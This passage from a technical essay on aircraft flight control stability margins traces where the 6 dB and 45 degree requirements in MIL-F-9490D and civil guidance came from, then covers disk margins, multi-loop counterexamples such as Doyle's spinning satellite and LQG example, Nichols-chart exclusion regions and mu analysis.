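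The FAA's special condition accepted the vibration instead of requiring strict compliance, based mainly on how the aircraft behaved with the new system switched off. Boeing had to show by test and analysis that, with the system off, the vibration would remain a stable limit cycle up to 15 percent beyond the dive speed, even after a disturbance larger than its usual amplitude. The vibration also could not endanger the aircraft or the people on board.

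With the system on, any loads from the vibration had to have a negligible effect on wear and fatigue. Boeing had to allow for icing, manufacturing differences, repairs and ageing, and show "a proper margin of damping" in flight tests. After a failure, the vibration must not prevent the crew from reading their instruments or recognising the buffeting that warns of a stall. Airlines must not dispatch the aircraft with the system inoperative.

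The new system's feedback loops needed "adequate stability margins", again without a number. A conventional margin would have been hard to apply to the vibration itself, because this mode was already unstable for small movements. Because the FAA required the aircraft to be safe without the system, its decision depended much less on how robust the system was.

Leth and Associates, the only commenter, objected that Boeing was solving a safety problem by adding an active system with its own risks. The firm feared that manufacturers would use the same approach for more serious design flaws, and wanted them to rely on passive remedies until the FAA had written general rules. The FAA agreed with many of these concerns but made no changes, replying that special conditions exist for such cases.

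The FAA was not prepared to approve a system that actively suppressed flutter which would otherwise grow until it destroyed the aircraft. Fifteen years later, Garcia still lists active suppression of this kind of flutter under future developments.

### Electric vertical take-off aircraft

Feedback matters even more for electric aircraft that take off vertically, since many of them would be unstable in hover without it. EASA wrote a special condition for these aircraft in 2019, based on its rules for small aeroplanes. Garcia describes the recent small-aeroplane rules as performance-based, meaning that the regulation stays general to allow flexibility and industry standards supply more of the detail. The FAA treats these aircraft as a special class called powered-lift, and in 2024 it published criteria for designs by Joby and Archer.

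Both authorities require that a pilot be able to control the aircraft without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards with industry, has added ED-295, a guide to verifying the handling qualities of vertical take-off aircraft.

### A buyer's specification and a public rule

An air force operates the aircraft it buys, so it can accept a lower margin in the contract if the contractor shows that 5 dB is enough and that a 6 dB design would respond too slowly. A civil regulator is not a party to the sale, and it acts for passengers who have no say in the design. Its binding rules therefore mostly describe a safe outcome, and it puts margins in guidance that a manufacturer can argue against.

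Manufacturers still have good reason to follow the guidance, because using a margin that reviewers already accept avoids another dispute in a long approval process. Garcia estimates that approving a large aeroplane typically takes five years and may involve about 1,500 documents, of which EASA may review 40 to 70 percent.

The civil approach makes it harder for outsiders to learn which margins a particular aircraft had to meet. The public could comment on the special condition for the 747-8, but the published condition does not specify how large the "adequate" margins must be. The FAA also relied on a means of compliance that it had agreed with Boeing.

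## Where the 6 dB and 45 degree figures came from

Neither the military specification nor the civil guidance derives its margins. The closest to an official explanation of 6 dB and 45 degrees is a single sentence in the guide to MIL-F-9490D. In it, Townsend and Raymond write that the specified values lie in the range used in earlier successful procurements, and that they consider these values the minimum for "largely trouble free service" in the fleet.

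### The argument from precedent

Engineers had built aircraft with roughly these margins and the aircraft had worked, so it was reasonable to argue that a new design with the same margins would probably work too and that the requirement could probably be met. But Townsend and Raymond do not name the aircraft or list their margins, and they describe no aircraft that got into trouble in flight because its margin was smaller. Without such cases, the record can show that 6 dB was enough but not that 4 dB would have been too little, so "minimum" is the least supported part of their claim.

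Most of the margins in that record were probably calculated rather than measured. Because of the cost, Townsend and Raymond advise against checking gain margins completely in flight and recommend only enough test points to confirm the trends that the analysis predicted. If earlier programs worked the same way, "values used" mostly means values computed from each contractor's model.

Some other numbers in the specification have much better support. To set the reliability requirements, Townsend and Raymond collected Air Force accident records from January 1962 to May 1973. The B-52, C-135 and C-141, all large aircraft, flew 12.2 million hours in that time. Their accident rate for material failures of the flight controls corresponds to one major accident over those hours. The F-4 fighter flew 4.1 million hours and had 14 such accidents, each of which destroyed the aircraft. Readers can check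 the required failure rates against these counts.

The same records don't help with the margins. They sort material failures by the system that broke, such as the brakes, the engine or the flight controls, so they would have no separate row for a control loop that became unstable while all its parts were working.

The layout of the margin table also points to judgement. Its values for normal and limit airspeeds form a ladder of four pairs:

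- 3 dB and 20 degrees
- 4.5 dB and 30 degrees
- 6 dB and 45 degrees
- 8 dB and 60 degrees.

In the normal speed range, the slowest modes are on the second rung, the main pitching and rolling modes on the third, and the aeroelastic modes on the fourth. At limit airspeed, each group moves down one rung. It seems more likely that somebody chose a scale and then decided where each case belonged on it than that six separate calculations of the likely errors produced four shared pairs in such a neat order. Townsend and Raymond do not describe how they filled in the table.

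None of this makes the values arbitrary. According to the specification's closing notes, the whole document is based on service experience to date, and a contractor may deviate from it by presenting test, simulation or analytical data. A number chosen by experienced people can be a good starting point for negotiating such deviations, but it is weaker evidence of how small the margins can get before flight becomes dangerous.

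### Two recommendations for the ground test

Townsend and Raymond cite specific research for only one value in the table, the 6 dB gain margin at zero airspeed. One of the two reports they cite recommends 6 dB, and the other recommends 12 dB.

The 6 dB recommendation comes from *Ground and flight test methods for determining limit cycle and structural resonance*, by Painter and Sitterle (1972). Both worked at NASA's Flight Research Center on stability augmentation systems for the X-15 rocket plane and three lifting bodies, research craft that got their lift from the shape of the fuselage instead of wings.

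A control loop can close through an aircraft's structure even on the ground without airflow, because the moving weight of a control surface shakes the fuselage and the gyroscope in it. Engineers can raise the gain until the vibration sustains itself. Painter and Sitterle proposed that the gain used in flight should never exceed 50 percent of the gain at which this happens.

Setting the gain at half its critical value leaves a margin of 6 dB. For example, if the vibration sustained itself when the system commanded 0.8 degrees of surface movement for each degree per second of rotation, the highest gain allowed in flight would be 0.4.

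Painter and Sitterle's second criterion, for limit cycles, was that the gain multiplied by the peak-to-peak rate of rotation could not exceed 0.5 degrees, so the oscillation could command no more than half a degree of surface movement. Townsend and Raymond only suggested that designers consider this limit to reduce wear, whereas the 50 percent rule became a requirement.

Painter and Sitterle compared flight data from the four types of vehicle with predictions from ground tests, and reported that both criteria worked on all four. This is the only test program that the guide connects to a particular number in the table. It is real evidence, but it has the same weakness as the argument from precedent, because if no vehicle flies above 50 percent of the critical gain, nobody learns whether 70 percent, a margin of 3.1 dB, would also have been safe.

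The rule also covers only gain, and only for structural resonance in a ground test. It therefore does not directly support the 45-degree phase margin, or the 6 dB required in flight for the main pitching and rolling motions. At most, it shows that engineers in a related part of the field already used a factor of two as a working rule.

The 12 dB recommendation comes from the Survivable Flight Control System program's final report, which Hooker and colleagues finished in December 1973. Hunter's *Survivable Flight Control System Fly-by-Wire Development and Flight Test* describes the program, which the Air Force started in July 1969, largely to find out whether fly-by-wire was practical for fighters. The program led to flight tests of an F-4 with four redundant electronic channels in place of the usual mechanical controls.

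A 12 dB margin would limit the gain to a quarter of the critical value. In the example above, the highest gain allowed in flight would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the system would damp the aircraft's motion only half as strongly, unless the designer found another way to suppress the vibration.

Townsend and Raymond mention the larger figure in one short sentence and do not explain why the F-4 program wanted it or why the specification kept 6 dB. One guess is that the figures differ because a pilot can often switch off a misbehaving stability augmentation system and fly on, but cannot switch off a fly-by-wire system that has no mechanical backup. Another guess is that timing played a part, because Hooker and colleagues finished their report when drafts of revision D were already out for comment.

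### What the margins have to absorb

The guide is more informative about what the margins are for. Townsend and Raymond list three kinds of variation that can move a real control loop away from its nominal gain and phase:

- errors in the mathematical model and in the data that define the nominal aircraft and control system
- changes in the aircraft's behaviour caused by the environment, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, minor material failures, and power supplies that are off their nominal values
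- errors that mechanics introduce when they calibrate, install or adjust equipment.

Testing can remove part of the first kind. When a slow motion of the aircraft differs from the prediction, engineers usually notice it in ground or flight tests and adjust the system until it behaves as intended. The adjusted system then becomes the nominal one, which leaves most of the low-frequency margin for wear, maintenance errors and other changes in service.

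Townsend and Raymond add an allowance for the minor modifications mentioned earlier, so that engineers do not have to alter the control system every time the aircraft changes. The allowance is partly for convenience. A smaller margin might be just as safe if engineers repeated the stability analysis after every change, but it would take more work to maintain.

Townsend and Raymond do not give sizes for the errors on the list, so 6 dB cannot be derived from the list alone. Suppose that model error could raise the gain by 20 percent, ageing and wear by 15 percent, poor calibration by 10 percent and later modifications by 15 percent. If all four occurred together, the gain would rise by 75 percent, or 4.8 dB. If we treat them as independent and combine them as in the earlier tailplane example, the rise is 31 percent, or 2.3 dB. Someone who accepted every item on the list could defend a requirement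 of 3 dB or 6 dB, depending on how far they wanted to allow for the errors occurring together.

The larger margins for aeroelastic modes allow for model errors that tend to remain after testing. Townsend and Raymond say these errors remain because ground mock-ups only approximate the aircraft, flight test time is limited, and the usual instruments are not good enough.

Even 60 degrees gives a fast mode little protection against added delay, which may be why Townsend and Raymond recommend gain stabilization for such modes. They describe it as a phase margin of 180 degrees. Designers commonly achieve it by making the feedback weaken at least fourfold for every doubling of frequency above the actuator's natural frequency. In one precedent they cite, a 1973 ride control program by Poyneer and Stockdale, the designers required 180 degrees for everything above 5 Hz, which is much stricter than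 the 60 degrees in the table.

The margins are smaller at limit airspeed because the Air Force accepted less stability there, not because it trusted the model more. The table therefore combines an estimate of the model's possible error with a decision about how much risk to accept, and readers cannot tell how much each contributes to a figure such as 4.5 dB.

### The B-52 control column

The only failure Townsend and Raymond describe in this discussion is the B-52 oscillation mentioned earlier. The A/A 42G-11 autopilot had a steering mode that treated the force of the pilot's push or pull on the column as a command. The control column began to oscillate the first time engineers installed the equipment in an aircraft, number 60-002.

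Townsend and Raymond conclude that an analysis of such loops should include the inertia of the column and the system that gives the pilot artificial control forces. In some aircraft, it may also have to include the pilot's mass. This advice and the engineers' decision to move the force sensor suggest that the loop closed through the column's inertia. When the autopilot moved the column, that inertia probably loaded the sensor, and the autopilot responded as if the pilot had pushed.

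This modelling error is hard to express as a percentage of gain, because an analysis that left out the column's inertia would not have included the loop that caused the oscillation. The contractor could have calculated a margin of 6 dB, or even 12 dB, for the modelled loops and still encountered the oscillation on the first day of testing.

The case is therefore a good argument for switching the system on before flight and checking for problems. It is much weaker support for a particular decibel figure, and Townsend and Raymond do not give the loop's gain margin before or after the repair.

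### Amplifiers, servomechanisms and the Honeywell study

Designing to a chosen margin goes back at least to Bode's 1940 paper on telephone amplifiers. In it, Bode also explained what a designer gives up to get a phase margin, which helps in judging whether 45 degrees is special.

Bode showed that, in a loop without pure delay, the phase depends on how steeply the gain falls with frequency. A steady fall of 6 dB per octave (a doubling of frequency) brings 90 degrees of lag, and 12 dB per octave brings 180. In between, each extra decibel per octave adds 15 degrees, so

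phase margin = 180° − 15° × (slope in dB per octave).

A designer who wants a 45-degree margin can let the gain fall by 9 dB per octave. For a 30-degree margin the gain can fall by 10 dB per octave, and for 60 degrees by only 8.

Suppose an amplifier needs 40 dB of loop gain at the top of its useful range, and the gain must then fall to 0 dB at the crossover frequency. With a 30-degree margin, the crossover is 16 times the highest useful frequency. With 45 degrees it is about 22 times, and with 60 degrees it is 32 times. The designer has to control the amplifier's behaviour over all of that extra range, so a larger margin makes the design harder. But the range grows smoothly with the margin, and nothing in the formula singles out 45 degrees, which is merely halfway between zero and the 90-degree margin of a simple integrator.

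During and after the Second World War, engineers applied the same frequency-response methods to servomechanisms, the feedback machinery that pointed guns and radar antennas. James, Nichols and Phillips edited one of the standard texts, *Theory of Servomechanisms*, published in 1947. Flight control engineers of the 1960s had learned from books in this tradition. They may well have brought with them a preference for a factor of two in gain and 45 degrees in phase, which are easy to remember and to read off a graph.

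That is a plausible history, but the guide does not document it. Townsend and Raymond list 87 references, mostly technical reports from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Neither Bode nor a servomechanism textbook is among them. They also say that their definitions of gain and phase margin, which apply in both directions, are common in flight control but differ from the classical ones in most textbooks.

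A better-documented precursor is *Design Criteria for High Authority Closed-Loop Primary Flight Control Systems*, a study by Hendrick, Bailey, Edinger and colleagues at Honeywell. Its Air Force report number is from 1971, although Townsend and Raymond date it to August 1972. Hendrick and colleagues worked out the gain and phase margins a control system would need to accommodate the tolerances in an aircraft's structural frequencies.

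This work comes closest to a derivation of anything Townsend and Raymond cite for the margins. But they use it as an example of the analysis a contractor could do in place of the table, and never say that its results went into the table. It may have influenced the 8 dB and 60 degrees required for aeroelastic modes, since it dealt with those modes. The only documented source for the 6 dB and 45 degrees in the middle row is still the record of earlier procurements.

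### The 1977 check on two aircraft

Soon after issuing revision D, the Air Force had two manufacturers compare it with aircraft they had already built. Northrop used the YF-17, a lightweight fighter that existed only as two prototypes. Lockheed-Georgia used the C-5A, an in-service transport with a maximum weight of 769,000 pounds. The work ran from April 1976 to January 1977, and *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977) reports the results.

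The two teams went through the specification paragraph by paragraph, using the ground test, flight test and analytical data they already had rather than flying new tests. For each paragraph they judged how fully the aircraft complied and whether the requirement was good, too lenient or too strict. They could also recommend a change to the requirement or supply new text for the guide.

The new specification did fairly well overall. Northrop accepted 183 of 249 requirements as written and Lockheed accepted 235 of 330, a little over 70 percent in both cases.

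| Paragraph | YF-17 compliance | Northrop's rating | C-5A compliance | Lockheed's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, general | Partial | Good | Full | Good |
| Stability margins (the table) | Partial | Good | Full | Too strict |
| Sensitivity analysis | Partial | Good | Full | Good |

In rating the margin table, Northrop approved of a requirement that its own aircraft did not fully meet, and Lockheed objected to one that its aircraft met. One of the teams also recommended changing the paragraph.

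Northrop attributed most of the YF-17's shortfalls, across the whole specification, to the aircraft being a prototype, and expected a production version to comply more fully. It could therefore call the standard reasonable even though the YF-17 had not met it. The summary does not state which of the YF-17's margins fell short, or by how much.

Although Northrop rated the margins paragraph "Good", it also put the paragraph on a short list of requirements that needed more research. It wanted real-time simulation of structural vibrations coupled to the control augmentation system, the electronic system through which the pilot normally flew the YF-17. Townsend and Raymond cite a 1975 conference paper by Arthurs and colleagues on how this system interacted with the dynamics of the YF-17's airframe.

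Lockheed may have objected because it believed that the C-5A's margins were larger than the aircraft needed and that a future transport could safely have smaller ones. It may also have wanted more freedom in future contracts. Its good rating for the sensitivity analysis paragraph fits either explanation, because that paragraph lets a contractor justify margins as low as half those in the table.

The objection is more surprising given the aircraft's different design lives. *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* gives a typical design life of 4,000 flight hours for a fighter and 30,000 to 40,000 for a transport. If a margin is partly an allowance for ageing, wear and years of small modifications, the transport would seem to need the larger one. But a transport manoeuvres gently and flies in a smaller range of conditions, so its maker may know its dynamics better. The table distinguishes the two types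 only by the lower frequency at which a large aircraft's structure begins to bend.

The exercise does provide some support for the claim about precedent. Manufacturers had designed both aircraft under revision C or requirements based on it, and the margin table was probably new in revision D. If so, Lockheed had met the table without designing to it. The C-5A had its own flight control specification, which may have contained similar margins, but even if it did, ordinary practice could achieve the new values. Lockheed thought that applying all of revision D would have changed the C-5A very little.

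The comparison cannot show that 6 dB and 45 degrees are the right values. Testing a threshold requires aircraft on both sides of it and a record of which ones had trouble. The two teams reported whether each aircraft complied but did not compare its margins with its history of oscillations, repairs or accidents. The YF-17 never served in a fleet, so it had no service history to compare.

Two aircraft would also be too few to validate the number. Even if both had met the table in full and never shown any sign of instability, two successes out of two would be compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with signs of instability in as many as 78 percent of similar designs. This calculation is only a rough guide because aircraft designs are not random draws from a population, but no reasonable adjustment would make two cases enough.

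Lockheed and Northrop, the judges, also had an interest in the outcome. Both expected to sell aircraft under the new specification, and a stricter rule would cost them money. That is a reason to give Lockheed's complaint somewhat less weight and Northrop's approval a little more. The two companies were also among the few organizations with enough data to do the work.

*Validation of MIL-F-9490D* explains that the two teams' assessments were deliberately kept separate and that reconciling them was outside the scope of the study. The Air Force was left with one manufacturer that considered the margins good but in need of research, and another that considered them too strict.

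## What the margins guarantee mathematically

A linear model with a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin stays stable if the gain of one path changes by a constant factor between 0.5 and 2, or if that path's phase shifts by less than 45 degrees, as long as nothing else changes.

The guarantee is a theorem about the model, so it holds without exception and doesn't depend on statistical evidence. It applies only when the gain factor is constant, because a gain that varies repeatedly between 0.5 and 2 can destabilize a loop that is stable at every fixed value in that range. The theorem also doesn't account for the pilot or for limits on how fast real actuators can move.

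Engineers need data from the real system to tell whether it stays within the permitted change. Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with frequency responses that the manufacturer Seagate measured on many hard disk drives. A simple design model fits the drives well up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis), but above that the drives depart from it in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a slow controller that works below those frequencies, but it is not enough for a faster one.

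### When gain and phase change together

The autopilot example from earlier, an integrator with a delay of 0.1 seconds, has margins of exactly 6 dB and 45 degrees. If its gain rises by a factor g, its phase margin becomes

phase margin = 90° − 45° × g.

Raising the gain by 50% (3.5 dB) reduces the phase margin to 22.5 degrees. The crossover frequency rises from 7.85 to 11.8 radians per second, where the same delay causes more phase lag. The time-delay margin falls from 0.1 to 0.033 seconds.

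If the ailerons turn out 50 percent more effective than predicted and some other error adds 30 degrees of lag, the aircraft will oscillate, even though each error alone is well inside its margin. Such combinations are common because errors in modeling an actuator or a flexible wing usually affect both gain and phase.

### The disk margin

The disk margin puts simultaneous changes into a single number. Multiplying L by a complex number f changes its gain by the size of f and its phase by the angle of f. The symmetric disk margin, the version most relevant here, considers all the factors

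f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ), where δ is any complex number smaller in size than α.

These factors fill a disk in the complex plane that contains f = 1, the nominal loop. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable with every f in the disk. For a loop that is stable to begin with, it equals the smallest value, over all frequencies, of

2 × |1 + L| / |1 − L|.

The numerator contains the distance from L to the critical point, −1, so a curve that passes close to −1 anywhere has a small disk margin. A given α guarantees stability for

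- pure gain changes from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α)
- pure phase changes of up to ±2·arctan(α/2).

A disk margin guarantees stability for changes in gain or phase alone, and for smaller changes in both at once. With α = 2/3, for example, gain alone can vary by a factor of 0.5 to 2 (±6 dB), and phase alone can vary by ±36.9 degrees. The loop also remains stable if gain rises by 50 percent while phase shifts by almost 30 degrees.

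Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires a larger disk, with α = 0.83, which covers gain changes of ±7.7 dB. The familiar pair of 6 dB and 45 degrees therefore does not correspond to any one disk.

The autopilot loop has an α of about 0.56, which guarantees only 5.0 dB or 31 degrees. The smallest change that destabilizes it, measured by δ, is a 58 percent rise in gain combined with 19 degrees of lag, at 12.4 radians per second. The classical margins are measured at other frequencies, the phase margin at 7.85 radians per second and the gain margin at 15.7. To raise α to 2/3, the designer would have to reduce K from 7.85 to about 6.8. The classical margins would then be 7.3 dB and 51 degrees, and the autopilot would take about 15 percent longer to correct an error.

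Other loops have a much wider gap between the two kinds of margin. Seiler and colleagues constructed a loop with seventh-order polynomials in its numerator and denominator that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable for gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, so it would pass a requirement of ±6 dB and ±45 degrees. But its Nyquist curve bends toward −1 between the points that set those margins. Evaluating their formula near 2.35 radians per second shows that a 10 percent rise in gain combined with 5 degrees of lag is enough to make the loop unstable.

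The table compares this loop with the autopilot and with the third-order loop introduced earlier.

| Loop | Classical gain margin | Classical phase margin | α | Guaranteed by the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator with delay | 6.0 dB | 45° | 0.56 | ±5.0 dB or ±31° |
| Third-order loop | 11 dB | 29.1° | 0.46 | ±4.05 dB or ±25.8° |
| Seventh-order loop | 6.4 dB up, 14 dB down | 45° | 0.13 | ±1.1 dB or ±7° |

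Engineers would be unlikely to design the seventh-order loop by hand. According to Seiler and colleagues, controllers that engineers shaped on graphs were too simple to have good classical margins and still be fragile to combined changes. An optimization program that searches a large class of controllers can produce such a loop, because it may improve both margins while making the loop more fragile. The precedents behind the 1975 values probably included few computer-optimized controllers, so they are weaker evidence for such designs.

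The disk margin is also useful in practice because its calculation produces a change that destabilizes the loop. For the third-order loop, this change can be a simple filter whose gain falls from about 1.59 at low frequencies to 0.63 at high ones. An engineer can insert the filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see its effect.

### The spinning satellite

A disk margin for one loop still assumes that every other loop is exactly nominal. The standard example of what can go wrong is a simplified spinning satellite from a 1978 conference paper by John Doyle. The satellite has two control inputs and two measurements, and its spin strongly couples the two axes.

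With either loop cut and the other closed, the loop transfer function is 1/s, a pure integrator. It has a phase margin of 90 degrees, and it stays stable if its gain rises without limit or falls almost to zero. Its disk margin is 2, the largest possible value for a loop like this. Yet the satellite becomes unstable if one input's gain falls by 10 percent while the other's rises by 10 percent.

The algebra is short. If the gains of the two inputs change by factors f₁ and f₂, the motion of the satellite follows from the roots of

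s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 0.

For positive gains, the satellite is stable only if the last two terms add up to more than zero. If f₂ is 1, the term with the 100 is zero and any positive f₁ is safe, which is why each loop looks so good by itself. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the sum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the satellite is unstable.

Raising or lowering both gains by the same factor is harmless because the two brackets then have the same sign. A test that changed both gains together would therefore miss the problem, but an equal phase shift of 5.7 degrees in both inputs would reveal it.

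The multi-loop disk margin lets each factor vary independently within its own disk. For the satellite it is 0.0997, equivalent to simultaneous gain changes of about 10 percent. When the two measurements are also subject to independent changes, it falls to 0.0498, or about 5 percent.

MIL-F-9490D tests one path at a time, so a system like the satellite could pass easily. Aircraft are usually less delicate, but Steele and Vinnicombe (2002), in *ν-Gap Analysis of Stability Margin Criteria*, found a similar problem in the HIRM+, a mathematical model of a generic fighter. Their single-loop results largely agreed with the standard method, but when they allowed changes at every input and output together, they found many more violations well inside the flight envelope. They also found fairly small gain and phase offsets that made the model unstable at those points, so the violations were not just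 a product of a cautious formula.

Designers can reduce the problem by making one loop much faster than the other. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), a workshop lecture, gives an example in which an inner loop with a bandwidth of 30 radians per second sits inside a slower outer loop, much as a pitch-rate loop might sit inside an acceleration loop. The table shows the disk margin when the first element in the chain (such as an actuator), the second (such as the airframe) or both differ from the model.

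| Outer-loop bandwidth | First element | Second element | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 15 rad/s | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

In the faster design, the equivalent phase guarantee falls from 43 degrees for the first element alone to 21 degrees for both.

### The regulator that came with margins

In the 1970s, it seemed that the linear-quadratic regulator might give designers good margins automatically. This method calculates feedback gains by minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. It assumes that sensors measure the system's whole state, meaning every variable needed to predict its motion.

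With one control input and full measurement, the optimal loop always satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1. Its curve therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around the critical point, and the margins follow from the geometry:

- The circle covers the real axis from −2 to 0. The gain can rise without limit, and it can fall by half before a point at −2 reaches −1.
- Points where the gain of L is one lie on a unit circle around the origin. The two circles cross 60 degrees away from −1, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

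The regulator thus tolerates any gain factor from one half to infinity, or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, whatever weights the designer chose. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) extended the result to systems with several loops and showed that the regulator also tolerates large nonlinear and time-varying changes, which a classical gain margin does not cover.

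Most aircraft do not measure their whole state, so designers usually added a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements and a model. The combination of regulator and filter, known as LQG, has no guaranteed margins, even though each part is optimal. Doyle (1978) showed this with a counterexample in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*.

His example has only two state variables, one input and one measurement. The designer chooses a weight q on the errors and assumes a disturbance of intensity σ. These determine two numbers,

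c = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator and e = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter.

If the real input is m times as effective as the model assumes, the system can be stable only when m is greater than 1 − (c + e − 4)/(2ce) and less than 1 + 1/(ce).

If q and σ are both 60, c and e are both 10, and the gain margin allows effectiveness to rise by only 1 percent or fall by 8 percent. If sensors measured both state variables, the same regulator would tolerate any rise in effectiveness and a fall of 80 percent. Choosing other weights does not make the margins adequate, since even as q and σ approach zero, m can't go above 1.0625 or below 0.875.

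The filter contains the model, including the assumed effectiveness of the input. When the real input is more effective than assumed, the filter incorrectly estimates how much of the motion came from the controller, and the regulator acts on that estimate. Larger q and σ reduce the upper margin toward zero, although control engineers had often regarded increasing them as a way to make a design less sensitive.

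Doyle's counterexample shows that the LQG method does not itself guarantee margins, so designers who use it have to check the margins of each design. Doyle did not conclude that every LQG design is fragile, and suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter could recover some robustness.

### Exclusion regions on the Nichols chart

European manufacturers handle combined changes in gain and phase more graphically. They plot L on a Nichols chart, with gain in decibels on the vertical axis and phase in degrees on the horizontal axis. Around the critical point at 0 dB and −180 degrees, they draw a region that the curve must not enter. A loop fails the requirement if its curve bends into this region between the points where the two classical margins are measured.

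*Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques* (Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen) describes the regions that industry used in the early 2000s. For a single loop with nominal parameters, the region extends to ±6 dB and ±35 degrees. When the analysis already includes uncertainty in the aircraft's parameters, a smaller region of ±4.5 dB applies. For changes in several loops at once, the values are 3 dB and 30 degrees.

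The drawn regions have straight edges, but if the largest is replaced with an ellipse of ±6 dB and ±36.87 degrees, the ellipse corresponds to a circle on the Nyquist plot. This circle crosses the real axis at −0.5 and −2, as the α = 2/3 disk does. The chart, which practising engineers developed, therefore imposes almost the same requirement as the formula from robust control theory.

Despite this agreement, the boundaries come from practical experience rather than calculation, according to Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004) in *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*. They describe the boundaries as "not sacrosanct". A small violation need not restrict where the aircraft may fly if further investigation shows that it is harmless. The region's shape improves on two separate margins, but its size is based on the same kind of evidence as the American table.

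The multi-loop check is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because engineers usually save time by testing only a few points on the boundary and applying the same gain and phase offset to every loop. Equal offsets are a reasonable model of low hydraulic pressure, which slows all the actuators together. But the satellite example shows that changes in opposite directions can be far more dangerous.

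### The structured singular value

The structured singular value, written μ, is a general tool for finding the smallest combination of changes that makes a system unstable. The engineer collects all the uncertain quantities in a matrix Δ and the rest of the system, as seen by those quantities, in a matrix M. At each frequency,

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

The determinant reaches zero when the system is on the edge of instability at that frequency, so a large μ means a small change is enough to bring it there. "Structured" means that Δ contains only changes the engineer considers possible, such as independent changes in particular channels. If Δ contains one disk factor for each loop, the multi-loop disk margin is one divided by the highest value of μ over all frequencies.

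Leaving out the structure makes the answer too conservative, because the worst case may involve connections between channels that do not physically exist. Burken (1992), in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, compared both kinds of prediction with flight data from NASA's X-29A research aircraft and noted that adding structure can reduce this conservatism.

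Δ can also contain physical quantities such as weight or aerodynamic coefficients. In the Harrier study, Bates and colleagues used five: the centre of gravity, the pitch inertia and three aerodynamic coefficients that were each uncertain by 20 percent. The usual industrial method calculates the stability margins for all 32 combinations of the quantities' minimum and maximum values. This method assumes that the worst case is always one of these combinations.

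At three of the seven flight conditions, the worst case was not at a corner of the parameter ranges. At 110 knots, it occurred with the inertia and centre of gravity near the middle of their ranges, where the curve came closer to the exclusion region than at any corner. In a multi-loop test at 90 knots, the corner method found margins of 15.5 dB and 41.2 degrees, compared with 13.97 dB and 37.9 degrees from μ analysis. These differences are modest, and the aircraft had plenty of margin by either method. Each new uncertain quantity doubles the number of combinations the corner method has to check, and beyond about eight quantities μ analysis was faster.

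Computers generally cannot calculate μ exactly, so engineers work with upper and lower bounds. Using the upper bound is safe but may reject a good design. Ten industrial flight control specialists assessed μ and four other new techniques for the project that Selier and colleagues describe. They liked that μ can clear a whole range of parameter values in one test, but objected mainly that it is conservative and relies on linear models. They preferred a computer search for worst cases, which can also handle nonlinear criteria but is not guaranteed to find the worst one.

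### What standards and designers use now

None of the US military or civil requirements described earlier sets a minimum disk margin or a limit on μ. The nearest thing to adoption is in Europe, where manufacturers use exclusion regions to show that an aircraft is ready to fly.

One obstacle was that the early multi-loop margins differed from the numbers designers knew. Chung and Shapiro (1983), at Lockheed, pointed out that two common formulas each cap one margin at 6 dB, the first for lost gain and the second for added gain, whatever the aircraft. Even an excellent system would therefore barely reach the requirement of at least 6 dB in both directions that designers were used to.

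A second obstacle is choosing the value. NASA teaches a rule of thumb of ±6 dB and ±37 degrees, applied simultaneously and independently at every input. This corresponds to α = 2/3 in the formula above, although the slide prints it as 1/3. The lecture adds that large systems often cannot achieve it, because more channels give errors more ways to combine. Engineers then set the value from their knowledge of the system. A standard that required α = 2/3 everywhere would therefore need many exceptions, but leaving the value open would lose much of the convenience of a fixed number.

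*Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (Lavretsky and Krstic, 2026) reports both gain and phase margins for a controller designed to reduce wing rock, a side-to-side rolling motion that some aircraft develop when flying slowly with the nose high. The controller, applied to a model of the F-16 fighter, combines a linear-quadratic regulator with a filter that estimates the disturbance from the air.

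When the loops are tested one at a time, the aileron loop has margins of 30.6 dB and 103 degrees, and the rudder loop has 31.1 dB and 79 degrees. When both loops change together, the guaranteed range is −5.7 to +23.1 dB in gain, or ±55 degrees in phase. The lower gain limit falls slightly short of 6 dB, but it comes from a formula of the kind Chung and Shapiro criticized, which can't give a limit below −6 dB.

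The added filter does not reduce these margins. It estimates only the part of the motion that the control surfaces did not cause, so a test signal injected at the actuators passes through the loop as if the filter were absent. This avoids the problem in Doyle's example, but only because the design relies on a sensor to measure sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side. Lavretsky and Krstic acknowledge that tactical aircraft often have to estimate sideslip instead. Such an aircraft would need a new margin calculation that includes the estimator.

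## Aircraft and rockets that could not meet the usual margins

Some vehicles have flown with less than 45 degrees of phase margin because their designers could not find a practical controller that provided more. This usually happens when the airframe diverges quickly and the hardware is slow to correct it.

### Instability and delay

The unstable airframe from the earlier example shows the problem. Its loop transfer function is

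L(s) = K e^(−sτ) / (s − a),

where a is the rate at which an uncorrected deviation grows, K is the feedback gain and τ is the total delay. If the crossover frequency is ω, then

phase margin = arctan(ω/a) − ωτ × (180°/π).

Raising K raises the crossover frequency. The first term then climbs toward 90 degrees, because the feedback is acting faster than the airframe diverges. But the delay also costs more phase at a higher frequency, so beyond some point a higher gain makes the margin worse. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best crossover at ω = a√(1/(aτ) − 1), and the margin there is

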